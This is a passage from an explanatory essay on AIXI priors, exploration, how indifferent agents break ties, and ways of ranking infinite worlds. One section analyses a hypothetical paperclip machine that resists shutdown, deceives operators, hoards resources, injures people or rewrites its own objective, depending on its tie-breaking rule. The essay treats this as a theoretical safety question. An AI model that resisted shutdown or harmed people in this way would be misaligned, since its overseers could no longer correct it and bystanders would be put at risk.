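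Leike and Hutter call the machine unnatural because its shortest program is longer than m bits. For an agent that lives for a million steps, every program would have to start with a million bits of scrambling. The machine also works only for a lifetime of m steps. After step m, actions reach the environment unchanged, so the result fails if the designer extends the agent's life and keeps the same machine. Prediction has a similar problem, since the bound on errors doesn't rule out an error at every one of the first m steps if the shortest program is longer than m bits.

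### The dogmatic prior

A different prior can make AIXI follow any computable policy, however bad. The forum discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* uses the example of an agent that keeps printing "I am stupid". Leike and Hutter start from an ordinary prior and add one environment that punishes the agent for deviating from a chosen policy. As long as the agent follows the policy, this environment produces exactly the percepts that the ordinary prior predicts. Once the agent deviates, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell.

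The dogmatic prior gives the punishing environment a weight of ½ and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. Only the ratio matters, so the punishing environment has a share of 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary prior a share of ε/(1 + ε). On a scale where the highest possible reward forever is worth 1, a deviation is worth at most

1/(1 + ε) × 0 + ε/(1 + ε) × 1 = ε/(1 + ε),

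which is less than ε. Following the policy is worth whatever the ordinary prior expects from it, because the punishing environment and the ordinary prior agree for as long as the agent obeys. The agent therefore keeps to the policy whenever the policy promises more than ε. With ε = 0.01, an agent that expects 2% of the maximum reward from its policy will not try anything else.

Evidence can't weaken this belief. While the agent obeys, both hypotheses predict the same percepts, so their probabilities never change. Only a deviation could tell them apart, and the agent refuses to deviate. The details of the punishing environment matter because an agent quickly rejects a hypothesis that predicts the wrong rewards for the actions it actually takes, as a participant in the forum discussion points out about a cruder version.

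Leike and Hutter apply this to a task in which the agent earns 1 for every bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic AIXI can keep following a policy that gets only every third bit right, although tossing a coin would get half right. An AIXI that maximizes only its next reward does learn to predict. When it can tell that the policy's next prediction will be wrong, it expects almost no reward from following the policy, so it would lose almost nothing by deviating.

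If the agent has a finite lifetime, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow any given policy for its whole life. The agent can go through only finitely many histories, and the policy has positive expected reward under the ordinary prior after each of them, so ε can be set below the smallest of these values. A dogmatic prior makes one particular policy the only optimal one, whereas the indifference prior makes every policy optimal.

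The dogmatic prior is also much more robust than the indifference prior. It already includes an ordinary prior, with a share of about 1% when ε = 0.01, yet it still controls the agent's actions. Its reference machine is less contrived because it needs a compiler of only about log₂(1/ε) bits to run ordinary programs, compared with m bits for the indifference prior. For ε = 0.01 this is 7 bits, which would hardly affect a predictor but can determine everything this agent does.

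### Looking for a neutral standard

These results undermine the main arguments that AIXI is the best possible agent. Hutter and Shane Legg defined the intelligence of a policy as its expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. AIXI gets the highest score by definition, but only if the measure and the agent use the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter prove that if the machines differ, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

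Without a prior, no policy is better than any other if "better" means doing at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. If two policies act differently after some history, there is an environment that produces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever for the first policy's action and 0 forever for the second's. Another environment reverses these rewards, so each policy does better than the other in one of the two.

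The agent needs a prior, but theorists have not found a natural one. Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the stable weighting he was looking for does not exist. One could also require short compilers to and from some standard machine. This would exclude the indifference prior for long lifetimes, but a dogmatic prior for a simple policy could still pass, and someone would have to choose the standard machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) instead averages over all universal machines and shows that this produces the same class of priors as choosing a single machine, so one still has to choose the weights.

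### The Gödel prior

Hutter also defined a computable variant of AIXI, called AIXItl. It considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. Because these estimates could be too high, AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a certain length and admits only programs that it finds a proof never overestimate their reward. It then takes the action proposed by the admitted program with the highest estimate.

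*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) constructs a reference machine that defeats this check. Alongside its normal work, the machine searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If it finds one, it outputs a value of 2, although the highest possible value is 1. Assuming that arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, so the machine's outputs are identical to an ordinary machine's. But a proof that a program never overstates its value would also prove that the search never succeeds, and hence that arithmetic is consistent. Gödel showed that arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. AIXItl relies on proofs in arithmetic, so it admits no programs, however generous its limits, and takes no action.

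The Gödel prior leaves AIXItl with an empty list of candidates, rather than a tie between options, even though the probabilities are the same as on the ordinary machine. The proof requirement causes this problem. Leike also considers AIXItl needlessly complicated. Approximating AIXI's calculation directly and stopping after a set time gives a computable agent without requiring proofs.

### Forced exploration and its cost

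After a single deviation, the punishing environment gives the dogmatic agent a reward of 0 whatever it does next, so that environment no longer affects its choices and the agent acts on its ordinary prior. This suggests making the agent explore by sometimes taking actions its own calculations reject. Exploration does not help under the indifference prior, because no record of actions and rewards can make the agent prefer one action over another within its lifetime.

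AIXI can explore too little even under a prior that looks reasonable. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a simple example with a Bayesian agent. One action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, it becomes at least 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries again, even if the action starts to give a reward at step 200.

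Laurent Orseau proved that every Bayesian agent that considers all computable environments has this problem in some of them. Such an agent is not *asymptotically optimal*: its expected future reward does not always approach the best that it could still achieve from its current position. Several agents with extra exploration do better:

- *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) adds exploration of decreasing frequency to an agent similar to AIXI, which then acts optimally on average in the long run, for some ways of discounting.
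- Thompson sampling picks an environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then picks again. Leike proves that the expected shortfall from optimal value goes to zero.
- The Inq agent, from Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn from doing so.
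- Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use a fixed rate of random actions.

Kim and Lee's agent never stops taking random actions, so they guarantee only that it eventually comes within a chosen distance of the optimum. For a distance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, their theorem requires that at most one action in 10,000 be random. It also requires that at least one of the agent's hypotheses correctly predict the rewards its own behaviour leads to.

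Another remedy is to make the agent optimistic, so that it acts on the most favourable hypothesis it hasn't yet ruled out. The possibility of hell then doesn't deter it as long as another hypothesis predicts more reward. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves that such agents eventually act optimally, but only for finite or compact classes of environments, which are much narrower than the class AIXI considers.

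All these guarantees concern the long run, so they don't cover an agent with a short life. They also don't require the agent to avoid disasters. Leike points out that once an agent falls into a trap it can't escape, all its actions are equally bad and therefore equally optimal. An agent's false belief that its actions make no difference may therefore become true if the belief leads it to explore and it falls into such a trap.

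Cohen and colleagues prove that any agent with this guarantee faces this danger. Suppose an asymptotically optimal agent stopped trying some sequence of actions. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but would give the maximum reward forever if the agent tried the sequence once more. The guarantee covers that environment, so the agent can never give up on any sequence. If one sequence has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving n attempts is 0.99ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. So the agent eventually either destroys itself or loses every opportunity to do so, which for a capable agent would mean losing most of its powers. The proof assumes only that the true environment doesn't offer nearly maximal rewards forever.

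The paper proposes an alternative agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor, such as a human expert, choose its actions. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more, and the probability that it defers goes to zero over time. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor, which is a weaker guarantee than asymptotic optimality. Mentee is also only as safe as the mentor's choices.

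## What an indifferent agent does

An agent whose options all tie still does something. Leike and Hutter use the term *argmax tie* for a case in which an agent has two optimal actions (the argmax of a list is the position of its largest entry). They add that how the agent breaks the tie is irrelevant and can be arbitrary, which is true by the agent's own measure. But anyone who lives near the paperclip machine, or wants to predict whether it will make 0, 10 or 100 paperclips in an infinite universe, needs to know its tie-breaking rule, which is not part of its objective.

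### Picking and choosing

The traditional example is Buridan's ass, a hungry donkey halfway between two equally good bales of hay. Champagne (2015), in *Don't Be an Ass*, notes that the Islamic philosopher al-Ghazali had already described a man stuck between two equally tempting dates. Al-Ghazali concluded that people must be able to tell two similar things apart when they act.

In a 1977 essay, Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser used *picking* to mean taking an option without preferring it to the alternatives, and *choosing* to mean taking one because of a preference. For example, a shopper who wants a can of soup picks one from a shelf of identical cans. In *Picking vs. Choosing*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein says that life is full of picking, and that it has the advantage of being easier and simpler than choosing.

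Champagne objects that calling a shopper indifferent doesn't explain why they took this can and not that one, since indifference may come before the act but can't prompt it. Jon Elster's answer was that some feature irrelevant to value causes the act, such as one option catching the eye. Champagne rejects this because he thinks adding such a cause turns picking into choosing, but under the definition above it is still picking. Sunlight on one bale can send the donkey to the left even if the donkey has no preference for sunlit hay, and the order of a list can make a program take the first entry even if that entry scores no higher than the rest.

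When a machine is indifferent between options, its tie-breaking mechanism determines what it does, and a programmer can usually find the line of code responsible. Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, argue that an agent facing a tie can create its own reason for choosing, that current AI tie-breaking mechanisms can't do this, and that AI therefore lacks a hallmark of agency.

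In his notes on *Buridan's Principle*, a paper he wrote in 1984, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport remarks that we don't see donkeys starving this way only because the chance of standing in exactly the right spot is infinitesimal. One step to the side breaks the donkey's tie. Moving wouldn't break the paperclip machine's tie, and neither would more knowledge. A machine that knew the location of every paperclip would still add 100 to infinity and get infinity. Its indifference doesn't fit Descartes's description of indifference as a defect in knowledge, which Champagne quotes.

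The donkey can also starve, which is worse than eating from either bale. Expected utility theory therefore requires it to eat but doesn't determine which bale it eats from. For the machine, standing still forever is exactly as good as anything else it could do.

### The sweetening test

By the small-improvement test (also called the sweetening test), the shopper's soup cans are tied, because a dollar taped to one of them would settle the choice. Suppose a musician can't decide between a job at a law firm and a place in an orchestra. If the law firm raises its offer by a dollar a year and the musician is still undecided, the two jobs are incomparable, at least by the musician's own preferences. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) uses the term "Hard Cases" for choices in which each option has reasons in its favour but those reasons don't settle which to choose. The test can't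 rule out that one job is better and the musician just doesn't know which, because an extra dollar wouldn't settle that doubt either.

Infinite totals fail the test even though they are tied, because extra paperclips don't improve an option by the machine's measure. Making an option worse is a better test. Suppose the machine could make 10 paperclips and then destroy all but five of the paperclips in the universe. That plan is worth 5, which is less than ∞, so the machine ranks it below making 0, 10 or 100. This is what we should expect from a tie, since anything worse than one of several equal options is worse than all of them. If the machine's totals were undefined because it also counted infinitely many staples as losses, an option worth 5 would rank neither above nor below the others.

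Trades between tied options can't leave the machine worse off by its own measure, though people might judge that they do. It could exchange 100 paperclips for 10, and then 10 for none, without a loss by that measure.

### Random choice

In *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, Stone (2014) distinguishes four ways to decide when reasons don't single out an option: picking, randomizing, deferring and judging. Randomizing looks like the most neutral of these for a machine. If the paperclip machine gives each of its three options an equal chance, it makes about 37 paperclips on average.

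But the result depends heavily on what counts as an option. Suppose that making any paperclips requires 20 correct movements in a row, and that the machine has five possible movements at each point. If it picks at random among three complete plans, which make 0, 10 or 100 paperclips, it makes paperclips two times out of three. If it picks each movement at random, it has about one chance in 95 trillion of getting all 20 right. An observer would see a factory with erratic output in the first case and a twitching robot arm in the second, even though the machine has the same objective and beliefs in both cases and is told to choose at random in both.

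### The first option in the list

Most programs don't randomize unless a programmer tells them to. They call a standard function that returns the position of the largest score. In NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work, this function is *argmax*, which is documented to return the first position if several entries share the maximum. The same rule is documented for *torch.argmax* in PyTorch, a popular library for neural networks, and for Data APIs' *argmax*, part of a shared standard for such libraries.

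NumPy treats positive infinity as a very large number, so three infinite scores are equal and argmax returns the first. The machine's choice therefore depends on the order in which the programmer listed its options, perhaps without thinking about it. The machine makes no paperclips if the list is 0, 10, 100, and a hundred if the list is 100, 10, 0.

Even the rule of taking the first entry isn't entirely reliable. In the forum thread *Why dose tensor.argmax return last index of maximum values?*, a user of PyTorch version 1.6 reports that argmax returned the last position for a list of four zeros, and another user recalls that version 1.7 fixed this. A routine update from the older version could have switched a paperclip machine from making 100 paperclips to making none. MindSpore, another neural network library, comes with a warning that its argmax may not return the first of several equal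 maxima on Ascend chips, so the choice of hardware can also change which option the machine takes.

Computers store undefined scores as NaN, or "not a number". The simple search program described earlier never selects an option with this score, but NumPy's argmax does. In an example from the NumPy documentation, the first entry is NaN, the others are 4, 2 and 3, and argmax returns the position of the NaN. AskPython's *Python np.argmax() function* reports the same behaviour in version 2.5.3 for a list that contains only NaN and 4. A second NumPy function, nanargmax, ignores undefined entries and finds the 4, but it stops with an error if every entry is undefined. So a machine choosing between a gamble with an undefined score and a certain 4 will take the gamble if its programmer called argmax and the 4 if its programmer called nanargmax.

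### Ties from rounding

A computer can also produce a tie when the exact values differ. Most software stores a number with 53 significant binary digits, or roughly 16 decimal digits. The larger the number, the wider the gap to the next one that the computer can store, and the computer rounds any sum that falls in between. Suppose the universe already holds N paperclips, with N finite, and the machine calculates the total for each option:

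| N | Gap between storable numbers | Stored total for making 10 | Stored total for making 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1/8 | N + 10 | N + 100 |
| 10¹⁷ | 16 | N + 16 | N + 96 |
| 10¹⁸ | 128 | N | N + 128 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2,048 | N | N |

With 10¹⁸ paperclips in the background, the machine scores making 10 the same as making none, but it still prefers to make 100. With 10¹⁹, all three options tie, and argmax returns whichever the programmer listed first. Neural network software often uses numbers with only 24 significant binary digits, and then 10¹⁰ background paperclips are enough to make all three options tie.

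Expected utility theory clearly recommends making 100 in every row of the table. The machine has true beliefs and a sensible objective, but it acts as though it had an infinite background because it adds a small number to a huge one, N, before comparing its options. It would avoid this problem if it left N out of the sum.

### Doing nothing

Leibniz held that an indifferent will does not act at all. *God's problem of multiple choice* quotes his view that Buridan's donkey would starve if its situation were possible, though he didn't believe such perfect balance ever occurs. The name "infinitarian paralysis" also suggests an agent that stands still.

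Inaction has the same value as every other option, so an indifferent agent has no reason to prefer it. If the agent does nothing, this is usually because the program stopped with an error or because a programmer deliberately chose inaction as the fallback.

The effect of doing nothing isn't obvious either, because inaction lets whatever is already under way continue, whether or not it is harmless. A machine that does nothing makes no paperclips if the wire press is off until the machine flips a switch, but it makes a hundred if the press is already running and stops only when the machine flips the switch. An agent that faces a series of ties and waits at each one can also lose everything, like the agent that never presses its button.

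### Habit and flat training signals

An agent could also break ties by doing whatever it did last time. Suppose the machine has made 100 paperclips a day for years in the belief that the universe is finite, and then becomes convinced that there are infinitely many paperclips. If it breaks ties by habit, it makes 100 the next day as well, and an observer would not notice that it no longer has a reason to. The change would show only when something disrupted the routine. If the press jammed, for example, the machine would clear it only if that was part of its habit, whereas a machine with a reason to make paperclips would look for a way to clear it.

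Something similar happens when developers train language models with *group-relative* methods. The best-known of these is GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same question, a grader gives each one a reward, and the method scores each answer against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

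Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose three of eight answers are correct and earn 1, and the other five earn 0. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is then zero too, so programmers add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The model's behaviour on that question then stays the same unless training on other questions or a separate penalty changes it.

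This happens often with easy questions. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time gets all eight answers in a group right about two-thirds of the time. Some developers discard such groups and use questions that still produce both good and bad answers.

Equal rewards produce a flat training signal, but we can't infer anything about the model's beliefs from them. The model may have no view about whether its answers make a difference. Its eight answers happened to earn the same reward, and a larger sample might well have included one that didn't. The paperclip machine's tie follows from its beliefs, so more attempts would not break it.

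Group-relative scoring shares two features with expected utility. Adding 1,000 to every reward in a group changes nothing, just as adding the same finite number of paperclips to every outcome doesn't change the machine's ranking. Tiny differences in reward can also affect the model as much as large ones, much as a machine that is 99.9% sure its press is disconnected still tries to make 100 paperclips. If seven answers earn 0.5 and one earns 0.501, the best answer gets an advantage of about 2.6, the same as if it had earned 1 and the others 0.

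### A second objective for ties

A designer might give the machine a second objective that it uses only when options tie exactly on the first. The value of an option is then a pair of numbers, and the machine ranks the pairs as a dictionary orders words, comparing the first numbers before the second. Philosophers and economists call this ordering *lexical*. If the first number counts paperclips and the second counts people kept safe, (3, 0) beats (2, 1,000,000). A weighted sum can't reproduce this ordering, because for any finite weight on paperclips, keeping enough people safe would outweigh one paperclip.

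When an agent's acts really cannot affect its first objective, its second objective alone determines which act it chooses. Gallow proves in *Instrumental Divergence* that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the first act and infinitely many favour the second. An observer who knows only that the agent has some second objective therefore has no basis for predicting which act it will take.

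The arrangement is fragile because, under a lexical ordering, any difference in the first objective, however small, outweighs the second. Suppose the machine maximizes the average number of paperclips per galaxy and, in ties, keeps people safe. If it is certain that the universe is infinite, it expects nothing it does to change the average, so it keeps people safe. If it assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to the universe being finite, making a hundred more paperclips raises the expected average by a tiny amount. That amount is above zero, so the machine makes the paperclips even when doing so lets people come to harm.

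The two objectives almost always conflict a little. Warning someone about a falling crate takes a second and some electricity, and a second of the machine's time has some chance of producing a paperclip. Warning and not warning would tie on the first objective only if these effects cancelled out exactly. An agent with any doubt that it is powerless would therefore almost never use its second objective.

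A machine that maximizes the *total* number of paperclips has the opposite problem. If it assigns any positive probability to an infinite stock, the expected total is ∞ for every option, so the options tie no matter what else the machine is uncertain about. The second objective then decides every choice, and the machine may never make a paperclip for its own sake. Finite-precision arithmetic can accidentally have the same effect. If 10¹⁹ paperclips exist whatever the machine does, rounding creates a tie that exact arithmetic would not.

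Telling the machine to treat small differences as ties can make its preferences circular. Suppose it ignores differences of fewer than five paperclips and has a second objective of saving electricity, which favours making fewer. It then prefers making 0 to making 4, and 4 to 8, because the first objective counts each pair as tied. But it prefers 8 to 0, because they differ by more than five, so every option loses to another.

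Sorting the totals into fixed bands, such as 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, removes the circle. The machine then treats 5 and 9 as equal, but the difference between 4 and 5 outweighs any amount of electricity. Near the edge of a band, a tiny change in probability is again enough to outweigh the second objective.

### Is an indifferent agent harmless?

Much of the worry about powerful AI systems rests on the thesis of *instrumental convergence*, and Gallow examines Bostrom's version of it. The thesis is that survival, resources and better technology would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of π would still benefit from more computers, and might resist being switched off.

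This argument doesn't apply to an agent that is sure nothing it does will affect its objective. In an infinite universe, neither getting more wire nor being switched off would change the expected value of the paperclip machine's objective, so the machine has no reason to hoard resources, deceive its operators or resist shutdown. To that extent, the claim that an indifferent agent is harmless is correct.

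But the machine also has no reason to refrain from any of these things. If it can melt down the factory's safety rails for wire, it ranks that option equal to the others. A kinder objective wouldn't help, since an agent that maximizes total well-being in an infinite universe ranks rescuing people and injuring them as equal. If one in a thousand of the machine's available actions would injure someone, and it picks at random, the chance that it has injured somebody after a thousand picks is about 63%.

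The tie-breaking rule also determines whether the machine accepts shutdown. If it picks the first option on its list, and "keep running" comes before "shut down", it keeps running. Random choice can favour survival too. Suppose the machine can either shut down now or stay on and do one of nine tasks. If it picks at random among these ten plans, it stays on nine times out of ten, because nine of the plans involve staying on. If it instead picks at random between shutting down and staying on, it stays on half the time. Gallow finds a related tendency in agents that do have goals. If an agent's desires are drawn at random, rational choice gives it some bias towards acts that leave it more choices later, although Gallow argues that this differs from a bias towards survival or power.

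Indifference is also easy to lose. A machine that is certain its press is disconnected is indifferent to being switched off. If it becomes only 99.9% sure, staying on is worth an expected 0.1 paperclips, and it will resist shutdown if resisting reduces expected production by less than that. Indifference that results from an infinite total persists despite this kind of doubt, but if a designer fixes the machine's arithmetic so that it can compare infinite totals, it will again have reasons to stay on.

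An indifferent agent has no reason to protect its indifference. Gallow finds that agents with randomly drawn desires are biased towards keeping the desires they have, but an agent whose options all tie has no such bias. If it can rewrite its own objective, it may do so as readily as it takes any other action. If it can affect the new objective, it would then usually have a reason to keep it, so it might lose its indifference by accident and never return to it.

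## Comparing options by their differences instead of their totals

In an infinite universe, the paperclip machine's options tie because it adds up all the paperclips in each possible world before comparing the totals, which are both infinite. The tie disappears if the machine compares the worlds place by place and then adds up the differences. At every place, it takes the number of paperclips there if it makes ten and subtracts the number there if it makes none. The difference is 10 at its own factory and 0 everywhere else, so the differences add up to 10.

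Most proposals for ranking infinite worlds build on this idea. They part ways over pairs of worlds that differ in infinitely many places.

### Adding up the differences

Tarsney and Wilkinson call the basic rule *Sum of Differences*. It divides each world into *locations*, which may be people, places or moments. At each location, one subtracts the value in the second world from the value in the first, and a location that exists in only one world counts as 0 in the other. If the differences add up to more than zero in whatever order one adds them, the first world is better. If they add up to exactly zero, the worlds are equally good. Suppose the values at successive locations are

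- in world A: 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, …
- in world B: 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, …

The differences are −1, 1 and 1, followed by zeros forever. Their sum is 1, so A is better, although both worlds have an infinite total. The rule gives no ranking when the gains and the losses are both infinite, because the sum then depends on the order of its terms, as it does in the Pasadena game.

The Pareto principle is weaker than Sum of Differences. It ranks a world where everyone has 2 above one where the same people each have 1, but it can't rank A and B, because B is better at the first location. Sum of Differences agrees with Pareto wherever Pareto gives a ranking. Tarsney and Wilkinson know of only three proposals that conflict with Sum of Differences, and all three also violate Pareto.

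In an infinite world, unlike a finite one, the comparison can depend on whether the locations are people or moments. Consider a case adapted from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, in which a room has one tenant at a time, forever. In world C, each tenant lives for 50 years and enjoys 10 units of well-being a year. In world D, the same tenants live for 100 years each and enjoy 9 units a year. Every tenant is better off in D, with a lifetime total of 900 instead of 500, but in every year the room contains 10 units in C and only 9 in D. Pareto over people therefore favours D and Pareto over times favours C, so no theory can include both. Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, argues for people. Other philosophers prefer positions in space and time, partly because these have a natural order and people don't.

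### Running totals

The overtaking criterion uses that order. It ranks one stream of value above another if its running total is higher from some point on. The plan that loses a million units in its first year never catches up with the plan that earns 1 a day throughout, so overtaking ranks it lower, as bias optimality does.

Overtaking can also rank streams that differ infinitely often in both directions. For the streams 0, 3, 0, 3, … and 1, 1, 1, 1, …, the first stream's running total minus the second's is −1, 1, 0, 2, 1, 3, …. This difference stays above zero from the fourth step on, so overtaking ranks the first stream as better, while Sum of Differences can't rank the pair.

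However, the ranking depends on the order of the values. If the same zeros and threes arrive as 0, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 3, …, the stream's running total falls further and further behind that of 1, 1, 1, 1, …. This dependence on order is tolerable when the values belong to moments in time, which have a fixed order, but it is harder to defend when they belong to people, because listing people by height is as legitimate as listing them by date of birth.

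Overtaking also fails to rank some streams that can be ordered. The running total of 2, 0, 2, 0, … leads that of 1, 1, 1, 1, … by 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so the lead vanishes at every second step and overtaking ranks neither stream above the other. A variant called the *catching-up criterion* requires only that the running total not be lower from some time onwards, so it favours 2, 0, 2, 0, …. Neither criterion can rank two streams if the lead alternates between 1 and −1 forever.

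Comparing options in pairs also doesn't guarantee that one of them is best. Under the overtaking criterion, drinking the improving wine a day later is always better, so the criterion doesn't stop the owner from waiting forever.

### Expanding regions of space

Space has no first place from which to start a running total. *Expansionism*, which Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan developed in the 1990s, starts from a point and adds up the value inside a growing sphere. One world is better than another if its total inside the sphere moves ahead and stays ahead. Suppose two worlds each have a planet at every whole number along an endless line. The planets' values alternate between 3 and −1 in the first world and are all 0 in the second. The first world is better because, from any centre, its total grows by an average of 1 per planet as the sphere expands, while the second world's total stays at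 0.

The result can depend on where the sphere is centred. Suppose every planet to the right of a marker is at 1 and every planet to the left is at −1. A sphere centred on the marker always contains a total of 0. A sphere centred ten planets to the right contains 20 once it extends past the marker, and one centred ten planets to the left contains −20. This world therefore comes out equal to, better than or worse than a world of zeros depending on the centre, and Ord notes that physical space is widely thought to have no privileged starting point. If the rule requires the same result from every centre, it can't rank these two worlds. It can still count the machine's ten paperclips, because a growing sphere eventually contains the factory wherever it is centred.

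Relativity adds a further difficulty, because observers moving at different speeds disagree about distances and durations, and therefore about which events a growing region has reached. *Infinite, invariant, impartial consequentialism* constructs cases in which expansionism ranks the same options differently depending on the observer's speed. Not ranking these options would leave large gaps in the ordering. Treating them as ties would make indifference intransitive, which exposes an agent to losing trades. The paper proposes to order events by the *spacetime interval*, a measure of separation on which all observers agree, and to spread value over regions instead of points. It relies on the claim that the region within a given interval of an event has a finite volume. In the flat spacetime of special relativity, the volume is infinite because the region extends along light rays forever, so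 the proposal needs a further restriction there.

### Long-run averages

In *Population ethics in an infinite universe*, Pivato recommends using the average well-being per person inside the growing sphere (a *Cesàro average*). The result then no longer depends on the centre, provided that widening a large sphere by a fixed amount adds only a tiny share of new people. In the example with the marker, a sphere reaching 1,000 planets in each direction contains 2,001 planets, so the total of 20 or −20 comes to about 0.01 or −0.01 per planet. This shrinks to zero as the sphere grows, so the average is 0 from every centre.

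But the machine's ten paperclips also have no effect on the result, as with any average over an infinite universe. The rule ranks 2, 2, 2, … above 1, 1, 1, …, but it ranks 1, 1, 1, … and 0, 1, 1, … equally.

A change that benefits everyone can still leave the average unchanged. Suppose the first person gains 1, the second ½, the third ⅓ and so on. After a million people the gains total about 14.4, or 0.0000144 each, and the average gain approaches zero as more people are counted. Nakamura (2026), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, accepts this limitation and replaces the usual Pareto principle with *uniform Pareto*, which applies only if everyone gains at least some fixed positive amount. In return, the criterion ranks every pair of streams that have averages, and small changes in utility never make the ranking jump.

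Some streams have no average. Pivato describes one that begins with 0 and continues with one 1 and one −1, then two of each, then four of each, and so on. Its running average returns to 0 at the end of every block of −1s and rises to slightly more than ⅓ at the end of every block of 1s. Nakamura shows that orderings with similar properties exist for all bounded streams, including those without an average, and that these orderings are compatible with criteria such as catching-up.

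### Hyperreal sums

Ord's proposal keeps both the finite and the infinite differences by using a richer set of numbers, the *hyperreals*. Instead of taking the limit of a sum's running totals, Ord treats the whole list of them as a number:

- 1 + 1 + 1 + … has the running totals 1, 2, 3, …, and Ord calls this number ω;
- 0 + 1 + 1 + … has the running totals 0, 1, 2, …, which is ω − 1;
- 2 + 2 + 2 + … has the running totals 2, 4, 6, …, which is 2ω.

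Losing one unit therefore makes an infinite stream worse by exactly one unit, and adding ten paperclips to ω gives ω + 10.

Two lists stand for the same number if they agree at a "large" set of positions. Any set that leaves out only finitely many positions is large. For other sets, such as the odd positions, someone has to choose whether they count as large, and the collection of all the large sets is called an *ultrafilter*. Of any set and its complement, exactly one must be large. Any set that contains a large set must also be large, and so must the overlap of two large sets. Mathematicians need the axiom of choice to prove that such ultrafilters exist, and nobody can write down an explicit example.

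Some sums depend on which ultrafilter is chosen. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. The sum is ω/2 + ½ if the odd positions form a large set and −ω/2 if the even positions do, so whether this stream is infinitely good or infinitely bad depends on an arbitrary choice. Ord therefore counts a comparison as determinate only if it has the same result on every ultrafilter.

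Ord finds that, with this restriction, the hyperreal ranking of streams is exactly the overtaking ranking. If one stream's running total is higher from some time onwards, the set of positions where it is higher is missing only finitely many, so it is large on every ultrafilter. If there are infinitely many positions where its running total is not higher, the set of those positions is large on some ultrafilter, and the stream isn't better on that ultrafilter.

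The table compares five streams with 1, 1, 1, …, whose hyperreal value is ω.

| Stream | Pareto | Sum of Differences | Overtaking | Average | Hyperreal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 1, … | better | better | better | tie | ω + 1 |
| 0, 3, 1, 1, … | no ranking | better | better | tie | ω + 1 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, … | better | better | better | better | 2ω |
| 0, 3, 0, 3, … | no ranking | no ranking | better | better | 1.5ω or 1.5ω − 1.5 |
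| 2, 0, 2, 0, … | no ranking | no ranking | no ranking | tie | ω or ω + 1 |

Ord acknowledges that an agent that only has to rank streams can use overtaking and ignore the hyperreals. The agent needs hyperreals when it must know how much better one stream is, for instance to multiply it by a probability. A one-in-a-million chance of ω is worth a millionth of ω, so tossing a coin to decide whether to accept Pascal's wager is worse than accepting it. Hyperreals also distinguish infinities of different sizes. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a civilization with a finite supply of energy could live forever by hibernating for exponentially longer periods between bouts of activity. Ord estimates the value of that future at around log ω, which is infinite but smaller than any fixed fraction of ω.

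A drawback of comparing options by their differences is that it seems extremely biased against delay. If an empty first period delays the stream 1, 2, 3, … by one step, the result is 0, 1, 2, 3, …, which is worth ω less. Any rule that respects Pareto must also rank the delayed stream lower, because taking one unit from every period of the original produces the same stream.

### Differences between gambles

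The same reversal works for gambles. The philosopher Mark Colyvan's *relative expectation*, from 2008, compares acts A and B by taking the difference in utility in each state s of the world, weighting it by the state's probability and then adding:

REU(A, B) = Σ P(s) × [U(A, s) − U(B, s)].

The St Petersburg game and Colyvan's Petrograd game both have an expected utility of ∞, but the Petrograd game pays one unit more in every state. Its relative expectation over the St Petersburg game is therefore 1, so it is the better game. By the same calculation, the Altadena game is better than the Pasadena game by 1.

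Meacham points out in *Difference Minimizing Theory* how much this depends on matching states. If each game has its own coin, the Altadena coin may first land heads on toss 3 and the Pasadena coin on toss 8. The gains and the losses are both infinite when summed over all such combinations, so relative expectation gives no ranking, even though using separate coins hardly seems relevant. The formula also assumes that the agent's act doesn't affect the probabilities of the states.

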